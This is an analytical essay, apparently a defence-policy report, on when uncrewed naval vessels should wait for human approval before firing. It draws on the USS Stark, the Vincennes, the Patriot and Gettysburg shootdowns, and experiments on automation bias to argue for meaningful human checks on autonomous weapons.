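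The agreement could also require a navy that picks up another's craft to report it at once and return it within 48 hours. Iran would have met that deadline in the Red Sea, but China would have missed it by about two days. The captor could still copy the data, but a deadline would give both governments a routine procedure to follow before either considered using force.

The United States has sent many uncrewed craft close to China and Iran, but Chinese and Iranian craft have rarely operated near the American coast. China and Iran may therefore see little benefit in protecting such craft. China's interest could grow as its own drones fly more often near Japan and Taiwan, within range of other states' weapons. Until then, a limited agreement to answer radio calls and return seized craft seems more achievable than a full one, because neither measure would require governments to reveal how autonomous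 their systems are.

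## When is waiting for a human decision worth the delay?

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew had followed the aircraft on radar for about ten minutes, and the captain had full authority to defend the ship, but nobody fired a weapon or launched a decoy. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) mentions the Stark as background to the decision to fire.

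A rule on human approval has to weigh the risk of acting mistakenly against the risk of waiting too long. Waiting is worth the delay if a check is likely to prevent a serious mistake and the extra time adds little risk. This is usually true when an adversary threatens only an uncrewed vessel, but much less often when a crewed ship is in danger.

### How the Stark's crew used their time

The US Navy (2018) released its investigation report after a freedom of information request. The table combines the report's timeline with distances from an article by the U.S. Naval Institute.

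| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 | The Stark's radar picks up the aircraft; the captain goes to his cabin at about this time |
| 21:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning; the officer in charge answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 | The aircraft turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The pilot fires the first missile; the officer notices the turn and has someone call the captain, who does not answer |
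| 21:08 | About 12 | The pilot fires the second missile; the crew makes its first radio call, and a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | About 10 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The Stark's crew was not waiting for permission from above. The rules of engagement told captains to take "graduated action" and said, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that investigators concluded the ship's weapons and sensors could have defended it if the crew had used them properly. The U.S. Naval Institute article expresses more doubt about the Phalanx gun, because the missiles came in near the edge of its firing arc and the ship would have had to turn.

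The officer had reason to expect no attack, because Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship. Shooting down the aircraft at 21:03 would have been very hard to justify. But the radar operator had asked to make a radio call, which would have done no harm if the aircraft was not a threat. The crew gained nothing by waiting the next four minutes because nobody used them to find out what the pilot intended.

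Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship so that they could aim its weapons at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, all of which they could undo. The pilot never turned towards them.

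### A budget of 90 seconds

Many anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the water, so a ship's radar cannot detect them until they come over the horizon. A radar 20 metres up can first detect a missile flying at a height of 4 metres when it is about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. If the radar is only 10 metres up, as it might be on a small vessel, the time falls to about 71 seconds.

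The table divides the 90 seconds among the steps needed for a remote operator to approve a defensive shot from a USV. The durations are invented but plausible.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The radar detects the missile and confirms that it is real | 10 | 80 |
| The USV sends the picture to the controlling ship | 3 | 77 |
| The operator notices the alert and looks at it | 12 | 65 |
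| The operator judges what the object is and decides | 20 | 45 |
| The command travels back | 3 | 42 |
| The weapon aims and fires, and the interceptor reaches the missile | 25 | 17 |

The operator's two steps take 32 seconds and the radio link takes six. A clearer alert would therefore save more time than a faster satellite. If the operator also had to spend 30 seconds calling the unit commander, the interceptor would be 13 seconds too late.

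With a supervisor on the loop instead, the weapon could aim while the supervisor looked at the picture, and it would fire at the last useful moment unless the supervisor stopped it. This would remove the delay, but the weapon would also fire if the supervisor was distracted or the link failed.

Some attacks leave no time for a remote decision of either kind. The captain of the destroyer USS Carney, which came under fire from Yemen's Houthi movement in the Red Sea, told reporters that an attack with an anti-ship ballistic missile lasts "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). His crew were aboard, with their systems ready. A controller who needs 32 seconds to notice an alert and decide would be too late. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second would take nine minutes to cover 27 kilometres, leaving ample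 time to ask for approval. A navy can therefore require approval to engage slow threats but not fast ones.

Checking can also start earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study for the US Congress, points out that long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an aircraft from take-off, which helps to identify it before it comes close. This works better for identifying an aircraft than for judging what its pilot intends. An American radar plane had reported the Iraqi fighter to the Stark more than an hour before the attack, so the crew knew whose aircraft it was, but they still misjudged what the pilot would do.

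### Six requests at once

The budget assumes that the operator is free when the alert arrives. If six requests arrive together and each takes 30 seconds, the operator decides the last one after three minutes, and the average wait is 1 minute 45 seconds. If all six concern incoming missiles, the operator has only 49 seconds between receiving the picture and the last moment to send a useful command. That is enough time for one decision, so the other five would come too late.

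Average arrival rates can hide this problem. Task & Purpose describes ten hours in which the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles. If those 14 weapons were evenly spaced, they would arrive 43 minutes apart and one operator could easily deal with them, but an attacker has every reason to send them in groups.

Waits also grow quickly as an operator gets busier. If requests arrive at random, on average one a minute, an operator who spends 30 seconds on each is busy half the time, and a new request waits about 15 seconds before the operator turns to it. At one request every 40 seconds, the average wait is 45 seconds. At one every 33 seconds, it is two and a half minutes, even though the operator is idle 9% of the time.

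More operators would shorten the queue, but each needs to know what the others have approved, or two may shoot at the same target. Software could put the most urgent requests first, though the operator then depends on it to identify them correctly. The operator could also approve several similar requests with one decision. That works well for six missiles on the same course, but it would be dangerous for six boats if one is a fishing boat.

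The Defense Science Board (1996), which advises the Pentagon, warned that slow identification could become a "choke" on firepower. It also thought that combining reports from many sensors placed too great a burden on people, and called for automated procedures. Software that combines the reports can shorten the 20 seconds of judgement without taking the decision away from the operator.

### Comparing the two mistakes

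A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its delay. Suppose software on a USV reports a contact that may be about to attack. The navy can let the USV fire at once or make it wait while a person checks. The result depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the contact is hostile, meaning that it is about to attack.
- d is the chance that checking reveals the mistake if the contact is harmless.
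- h is the added chance of loss caused by waiting if the contact is hostile. It includes cases in which the person wrongly clears an attacker.
- W is the cost of a wrongful strike.
- L is the loss if the attack succeeds.

If the USV fires at once, it hits a harmless contact with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × W. A check prevents a share d of those mistakes and therefore saves (1 − p) × d × W. But if the contact is hostile, the delay adds an expected loss of p × h × L. Waiting is better when

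(1 − p) × d × W > p × h × L.

This illustrative example uses d = 0.6, h = 0.2 and W = 50, and counts the loss of the USV as 1. No navy has measured these values. If only the USV is at stake, waiting is better until p passes about 0.993, so the software would have to be more than 99% sure before firing without a check made sense. If a crewed ship is at stake, with L = 100, waiting is better only until p passes 0.6.

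The next table shows how these thresholds change with the danger of waiting.

| What the attack threatens | h = 0.05 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The USV alone (L = 1) | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.974 |
| A USV with valuable secrets aboard (L = 10) | 0.984 | 0.938 | 0.789 |
| A crewed ship (L = 100) | 0.857 | 0.600 | 0.273 |

For the USV alone, the threshold hardly moves even if waiting is very dangerous, but for a crewed ship it depends heavily on the time available. The quality of the check also matters. If the person approves almost everything and catches only one mistake in ten, the threshold for the crewed ship at h = 0.2 falls from 0.6 to 0.2, because the navy still takes on the risk of waiting but avoids few mistakes. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch such mistakes.

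Shooting at an incoming missile is a special case, because a wrong shot usually wastes an interceptor and kills nobody. With W = 0.5 and h = 0.9, firing at once is better once p exceeds 0.25, even if only the USV is at stake. This supports the common practice of letting defensive guns fire at missiles automatically, provided airliners and other crewed aircraft do not resemble the targets. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, likewise treats missile defence as a separate category, which armed forces generally accept as necessary.

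The same inequality applies to consulting a more senior officer. Suppose asking the theatre commander raises the chance of catching a mistake from 0.6 to 0.7, but raises the added risk from 0.2 to 0.35. The second opinion is worth having until p passes 0.97 for a USV alone, but only until p passes 0.25 for a crewed ship. Deveraux's warning against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels is a good argument when crews are in danger. It is much weaker for a USV on its own, where the senior officer's time may be in shorter supply than the seconds available for a decision.

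Sometimes no answer comes, and the USV must either fire or hold its fire. If an unopposed attack would certainly succeed, then at these costs firing is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.98 to save the USV, or one third to save a crewed ship. A navy should therefore program a lone USV to hold its fire if nobody answers. A USV that protects a crewed ship may need different orders, which a commander has to settle before launch. The law may also require a higher probability than these costs do, since a one-in-three chance of attack would not satisfy most tests of hostile intent.

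### The same trade-off in friendly fire

Armed forces face a similar trade-off when they try to avoid killing their own troops. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths, or 24%, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide*. Stricter identification rules reduce such deaths, but they also make soldiers hesitate, which increases losses to the enemy. The office drew total losses as a U-shaped curve, with the lowest point somewhere between no precautions and very strict ones. The Defense Science Board drew a similar curve and concluded that "minimum casualties is usually not the same as minimum fratricide".

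Neither curve comes from measurements, and the Defense Science Board acknowledged that commanders cannot see their own curves and must use judgement. The shape is still convincing. An Army officer quoted in DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999) said that American weapons could kill from farther away than soldiers could tell friend from foe, and that a soldier who waited to be sure had lost the advantage.

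Better identification lets a commander fire sooner without killing more friendly forces, which in the model means a higher d for any given h. A navy that finds human approval too slow could therefore improve its cameras and displays before it removes the approval.

These studies assume that a war has begun, so they apply imperfectly to a crisis. A soldier who holds fire in a war leaves an enemy free to shoot, whereas a captain who holds fire in a crisis will usually find that there was no attack. A wrongful strike also does more harm in a crisis, because it can start the war. If W were 5,000, waiting would be better for a crewed ship until p passed 0.993, the same threshold as for the USV alone in the first example. But losing the ship might start the same war, and if L were also 5,000, the threshold would fall to 0.75.

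### Why irreversible choices make waiting more valuable

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open while studying land development. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper the same year, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Preserving the area keeps the choice open, because a government can still develop it next year but cannot bring a valley back after building a dam.

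Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. A planner who replaces the unknown future benefits with their average, and commits now, gets the better of two averages. A planner who waits, learns the true benefits and then chooses gets the average of the better outcomes. The second amount is never smaller, and the difference is the option value:

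option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are the benefits of the two choices and E means the expected value. The result does not require the planner to dislike risk.

The same reasoning applies to a decision to fire. Suppose there is an even chance that a contact is an attacker (p = 0.5), a wrongful strike is a loss of 50, and an unopposed attack on a crewed ship is a loss of 100. A commander who must commit now faces an expected loss of 25 from firing and 50 from never firing, so firing is better. An instant, perfect check would be worth 25, because the commander would fire only at real attackers and the expected loss would fall to zero. A check that catches 60% of mistakes would be worth 15. If waiting for that check gives a real attacker an added 0.2 chance of destroying the ship, the delay adds an expected loss of 10. That is less than 15, so the commander should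 still wait.

Fisher stresses that the option to wait has value only if waiting brings information and the choice stays open. An operator who looks at a frozen picture for 30 seconds gets no new information. If the operator sees only the data the software has already analysed, the check may add little unless the operator can interpret the data better than the software.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that the original model also assumes information arrives simply as time passes. At sea, people often have to act to get it, such as by calling a boat, turning to see whether it follows, or sending a drone for a closer look. Aboard the Stark, the order to wait stopped the radar operator from asking the one person who knew the answer.

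Doing nothing can be irreversible too. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers a lake that pollution will damage permanently after some critical period. A government that controls the pollution now can lift the controls later if the danger proves exaggerated, but if it delays, it may lose the lake. In this case, acting early keeps the options open, and Fisher and Hanemann call the error of delaying a "sin of omission rather than commission".

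A ship under threat cannot recall a missile it has fired or undo a hit it has suffered, so irreversibility alone does not favour waiting. Fisher and Hanemann compare the value of later information after each possible choice, and add a premium to the choice that leaves more room to use it. For the Stark at 21:03, the premium would have gone to arming the decoys, because the crew could still have fired or let the aircraft pass. By 21:08 a missile was in the air, and the crew had little left to learn and almost no time to act on it.

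### Steps short of destroying the target

Several actions can reduce the danger while a person decides. The table ranks four of them by how much they preserve, from most to least.

| Step | What it preserves | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Lives, property, secrets and the choice to return or fire later | Contact with the warships; the opponent learns that pressure works |
| Warn | Lives, property and the choice to fire; the contact's response also gives information | Some surprise and a few seconds |
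| Jam | Lives, in most cases, and the choice to fire | The opponent can record the signal; nearby ships may lose navigation or radio |
| Disable | Usually the crew's lives | The damage lasts, a boat may drift into danger, and its government may call it an attack |

The ranking is not the order in which to use the options. Withdrawing preserves the most, but a USV at 30 knots covers only 1.4 kilometres in 90 seconds, too little to escape a missile's reach. It works better against a patrol boat that is no faster than the USV. A warning usually makes sense first because it is quick and a reply may settle the question, and it is worth repeating. Under the rules in force for the Stark, crews were not to stop after one step, and the prescribed warning gave the contact's course and speed and asked for its identity and intentions. The crew's two late calls left out part of this warning.

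If the USV jams a boat's radio, the crew cannot answer the warning, and their silence then looks like hostile intent. The operator should send the warning before authorising the jammer, or leave the distress channel clear.

Disabling a vessel, for example by shooting at its engine or tangling its propeller, comes closest to lethal force because a person may be standing next to the engine. Disabling a vessel therefore needs the same approval as a lethal shot unless the vessel is uncrewed.

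A vessel can prepare its defences during any of these steps. A sailor on the Stark took about 45 seconds to go on deck and arm the decoy launchers, which release clouds of metal strips to confuse a missile's radar. Software on a USV could arm them in a second, and releasing the strips would hurt nobody. If such measures reduced the added risk of waiting from 0.2 to 0.05, waiting would be the better choice for a crewed ship up to a p of 0.857 instead of 0.6. If a warning also raised the chance of discovering a mistake from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold would rise to 0.889.

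Decoys and quiet preparation are therefore good candidates for advance authorisation. Visible preparation needs more care. The Coontz's crew could reasonably put a missile on the launcher because the pilot was 39 miles away, but doing the same 500 metres from a foreign frigate might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The hardest quantity to estimate is p. One could start from the 330 Iraqi missions flown without an attack on an American warship. A standard statistical rule for events that have not yet happened adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary harmless flight, which gives a chance of attack of 1 in 332, or 0.3%. This estimate is doubtful because most of those missions probably came nowhere near an American ship.

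The estimate should change with the aircraft's behaviour. The fighter's radar locked on to the Stark for several seconds at 21:02, and the aircraft turned towards the ship three minutes later. Suppose that attackers are 20 times as likely as harmless pilots to lock on, and 100 times as likely to turn towards the ship. If the two signs are independent, p rises from 0.3% to about 86%, well above the 0.6 threshold for a crewed ship. But if attackers are only five times as likely to lock on, p rises to 60%, almost exactly the threshold. Nobody in the control room could have known which ratio was right, and software would have no better source for it.

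Knowing the other government's policy would not have helped much either. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot felt sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had declared closed, where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. Iraq had no wish to fight the United States, but the pilot attacked by mistake, so p has to include attacks by people who have misidentified their target.

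How bad each outcome would be is uncertain in a different way, because it depends on values. Somebody has to decide whether a wrongful strike is half as bad as losing a crewed ship, and whether foreign sailors count as much as the navy's own. As with the thresholds for hostile intent, engineers should not make these choices. Political leaders would probably be reluctant to write these judgements down as numbers, but they could approve the resulting rules, such as a ban on lethal force to save an empty vessel. The wargames on lost drones give leaders some reason to keep L low for a USV.

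The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that faking the identity of civilians or enemies makes it harder to limit harm to civilians. An attacker who imitates a fishing boat lowers the operator's estimate of p, the probability that the boat is hostile, and so is more likely to be cleared. He can also make a harmless boat look dangerous, for instance by mounting a radar on it, in the hope that the USV will sink it. A longer check may not expose either trick if all the evidence comes from sensors that the opponent has learned to fool. A second source, such as a coastguard's record of the boat or a camera on another vessel, would help more than studying the same picture for another 30 seconds.

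An opponent can also exploit the delay itself. If he learns by experiment that the USV never fires within 40 seconds of an approach, he can plan an attack that takes 35 seconds. He can send five cheap drones ahead of one missile so that the request to fire on the missile goes to the end of the queue, or jam the link and attack while the USV waits for an answer. h then rises as the opponent learns, so it is no longer a fixed property of the weapon and the radio.

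Directive 3000.09 already requires tests of autonomous weapons against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", as Deveraux notes. A navy should test its approval procedure the same way, using a team that knows the rules and tries to act before a human can decide. If the team keeps succeeding, letting the USV release decoys and move away without approval may be enough. Letting it fire at crewed boats without approval would also remove the delay, but it would give the opponent an easier way to provoke a wrongful strike.

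## How well do people decide when asked to approve or veto a machine's action?

The calculation of when to wait assumed, for illustration, that a person who checks a target catches 60% of mistakes. Several shootings suggest that the true rate can be far lower. American forces shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a US Navy jet in 2003 and another in 2024. Each time, someone had the authority to stop the shot, and there was evidence of the mistake aboard or nearby. Human approval can prevent such errors, but mainly when the approver has their own evidence and can refuse without serious consequences.

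| Shooting | Time available | What the display showed | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser USS Vincennes, 1988 | About four minutes after the captain first heard of the aircraft; under one minute for his final choice | Consoles showed the aircraft climbing; the large screens could not show altitude | The captain's adviser did not check spoken reports against his console |
| Patriot air-defence missile battery, 2003 | A few seconds between the operator's order and the launch | A ballistic missile heading for the defended area | The operator did not examine the track |
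| Cruiser USS Gettysburg, 2024 | No public figure; the two launches came about a minute apart | "Unknown" aircraft, which the crew took for cruise missiles | Faulty identification equipment; nobody ordered a halt in time |

### Correct data on the Vincennes

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the shootdown from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes. The ship detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Captain Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds later, having spent much of that time fighting Iranian gunboats.

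The crew's first error was to misidentify the aircraft. A sailor queried it with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which prompts an aircraft's transponder to send a code, and briefly received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used. Flight 655 was not sending that code. The sailor had left the equipment's range setting on the airport, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced an F-14, and the label went into the ship's computer. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

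A petty officer then called out repeatedly that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the altitude on his own console, although he had a minute and 40 seconds to do so. He said later that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. Medical specialists who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject data that do not fit it.

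Rogers had also consulted the admiral commanding the task force, who agreed that he could fire if the aircraft kept coming but told him to warn it first. This second approval did little to test the identification, because the Vincennes had reported the aircraft as an F-14. Rogers's adviser then wanted to fire at 20 nautical miles, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The delay gained more than a minute, but nobody used it to check the aircraft's altitude.

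The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that one piece of information would have decided the outcome, since the aircraft was flying straight at the ship and not answering warnings. Crowe may be right about the altitude alone, but the F-14 label made the silence look sinister and the supposed dive look like an attack, so each error made the next one easier to believe.

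The crew's recent experience also gave it reason to expect a fighter. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July, so a crew that judged by all the traffic overhead would have expected an airliner.

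The mistakes also reached the public. Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct advice. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official report does not support this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". The computer tracked the aircraft accurately, but the crew misreported the track and mislabelled it. Telling the crew to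 trust the computer's identification would not have helped, because its only identification was the label they had entered.

### The Patriot and the Gettysburg

In the Patriot case, the machine was wrong. On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18C jets returning from Baghdad flew into an area that a Patriot battalion was defending. According to CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy (not CNAS), a radar aircraft had reported both jets as friendly. The Patriot system did not match that report to its own tracks, and it misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operate mode, and the system fired by itself, killing one of the pilots.

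That order was the last human decision, so it amounted to approval to fire, even though it concerned only the state of the launchers and not a target. An operator can give such an order without feeling that they are judging a particular aircraft. The same danger exists on any vessel where one command both readies a weapon and lets it choose when to shoot. Ten days earlier, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the jet as an anti-radar missile.

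On the night of 21 December 2024, the crew of the Gettysburg, which handled air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at Super Hornet jets returning to the carrier. The first destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

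The cruiser's data link had been unreliable for weeks, its IFF equipment had recurring faults, and a helicopter landing had required the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the shooting. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF system was not working. They therefore took the absence of a friendly signal as evidence about the jets rather than as a sign of a fault in their own equipment.

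There was a chance to veto the second shot, but no one took it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times' account of the investigation. Only an order within about the first minute could have prevented the shot at the second jet, but the rest of the delay still mattered because the Gettysburg had also targeted a third.

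The investigators judged the Gettysburg captain's decision to shoot by all the information available to him and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Crowe had judged Rogers more leniently, by what was in Rogers's mind at the time. Crowe's standard is reasonable for deciding whether to punish an officer, but a navy needs the stricter one to find out whether an approval step works, because the step is meant to uncover what the approver does not yet know.

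### What the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable.

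Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the picture hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They answered, usually received a suggestion from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

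Kahn and colleagues summarise the result as a curve: people with a little knowledge of AI tend to trust it too much, and those with more knowledge judge it more accurately. Participants were also more likely to switch when told that the source had been extensively tested.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and the comparison group in 18.2% (15.0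 to 21.3%), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds.

This is good evidence that the two groups behaved differently, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI may have helped, but in the researchers' own analysis, a participant's background in AI did not predict the error. The cadets also volunteered for a small course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common.

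Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%). The researchers see this as well-judged confidence. That would be fair outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the "tested" advice was no more likely to be right. A supplier's assurance could sway officers in the same way.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures look too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them, would produce about 1,580 trials with advice in total, and the analysis contains 1,592. It therefore seems to include trials in which people were right from the start, agreed with the advice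 and kept their answer. If so, most of the trials counted as rejections may be ones in which people agreed with the AI.

The same problem makes it unsafe to conclude that cadets catch 92% of a machine's mistakes. Someone whose first answer matched the machine's wrong advice had no reason to switch, and would count as having resisted it. Participants also gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator at a console often sees the machine's label first. Answering first probably protects people from automation bias, so navies might ask operators what they see before showing them the software's classification.

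### Approving is different from vetoing

The experiment cannot show how well a supervisor would veto an action, because participants always received a prompt before they could change anything, whereas a supervisor with a veto has to notice the problem and interrupt without being prompted. The test also took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to reveal much loss of vigilance, the decline in attention when people watch for rare events.

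Suppose a weapon picks 100 wrong targets, and the operator is paying attention for 80 of them and catches 60% of those. If the weapon needs approval to fire, it fires at 32 wrong targets, since the 20 that the operator never looked at get no approval. If it fires unless vetoed, it also fires at those 20, which makes 52. If the operator approves out of habit when distracted, the total is 52 under both arrangements. But when approval is required, an operator who is inattentive 20% of the time and doesn't approve out of habit would leave the weapon idle in 20 of 100 real attacks.

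Operators are likely to approve recommendations more habitually as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an operator handles 50 a day, a mistake appears about once every 20 days. On the other days checking finds no errors, so the operator learns to see it as wasted effort.

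A more accurate machine can be safer even if its operator catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and the operator catches 60% of its mistakes, 4 errors get through per 100 recommendations. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and a bored operator catches only 10% of its mistakes, 0.9 get through. In the second case nearly all the safety comes from the software, so a government that described the operator as the safeguard would mislead people.

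Supervisors may also let a doubtful shot proceed because they expect less blame for failing to veto a wrongful strike than for approving one. Psychologists have found that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action with the same result. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes military supervisors slower to intervene, but a navy that relies on vetoes should test it.

### When people held back

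Those who want a person to make the final decision argue that people notice things no sensor was built to find. Ramos (2026) makes this case in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

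The incident is an example of human error, so it does not show that a person stopped a machine or would have done better than one. Ramos accepts that software that compared the sensors and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He argues for keeping people in charge of close combat among civilians, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean. A strait full of fishing boats falls between these two settings.

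The Soviet submarine B-59 offers a more direct example of restraint. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. It had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and the temperature on board had reached 45°C. Leys writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the officers considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused because he did not believe the Americans were attacking. The launch could not go ahead without his consent.

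The evidence for this version is fairly thin. Leys, a legal scholar, relies on a historian's 2005 article and a newspaper report, and the newspaper is his source for the rule that made Arkhipov's refusal decisive. It is therefore uncertain how close the submarine came to firing. Even if the account is fully accurate, it also describes frightened people who might have started a nuclear war by firing without contact from Moscow, which software could have been programmed never to do. The episode supports requiring a second person's consent more than trusting human judgement in general.

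CNA describes a better-documented case from Afghanistan. In February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours and wrongly concluded that they were a threat. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. When the pilots saw people running in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear, they stopped firing and reported that they might have hit civilians. A system looking for vehicles could easily have ignored the clothing, but the pilots recognised it only after the first missiles had landed. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

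These cases do not show how often people prevent mistakes, because a wrongful strike leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry, while a decision not to fire may leave no record. The known cases therefore probably understate how often operators hold fire. However, CNA found that misidentification, often involving human judgement, caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. That figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate, so it does not show that a machine would have done better.

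### What makes an approval real

The approver needs time, but the Uruzgan attack shows that even hours may not be enough, while the adviser on the Vincennes needed only a few seconds to read an altitude. The approver also needs information from outside the recommendation. If two people each miss 40% of mistakes and work from separate evidence, about 16% will get past both. If they rely on the same false report, the second may catch none of the first's mistakes, as happened when the admiral heard about an F-14. In Uruzgan, analysts watching the drone's video reported that children were present, but could reach the soldiers on the ground only through the drone's crew, and the soldiers never heard about the children. The operator of an armed USV should be able to see the raw camera picture and the contact's recent track, and to talk directly to anyone else who is watching. The display should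 also show which sensors are broken, information the Gettysburg's crew lacked.

Operators have to train with the people and equipment they will work with. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. On the Vincennes, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a new position and put an inexperienced one in the old job, which in Crist's view removed a double check. A navy could also insert false recommendations into exercises and count how many each operator catches. That would replace the invented 60% with a measurement and give operators a reason to keep checking the recommendations.

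A heavy workload can lead even a well-trained crew to decide badly. While the airliner approached, the Vincennes was firing at boats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots sent books and loose equipment flying in the control room. An operator steering one USV through traffic should not also have to approve another's use of weapons. CNA recommends doing some of the work during planning, for instance by studying normal civilian activity in the area. It reports that NATO's force in Afghanistan did this from 2009 and caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. Several other practices changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much the preparation contributed.

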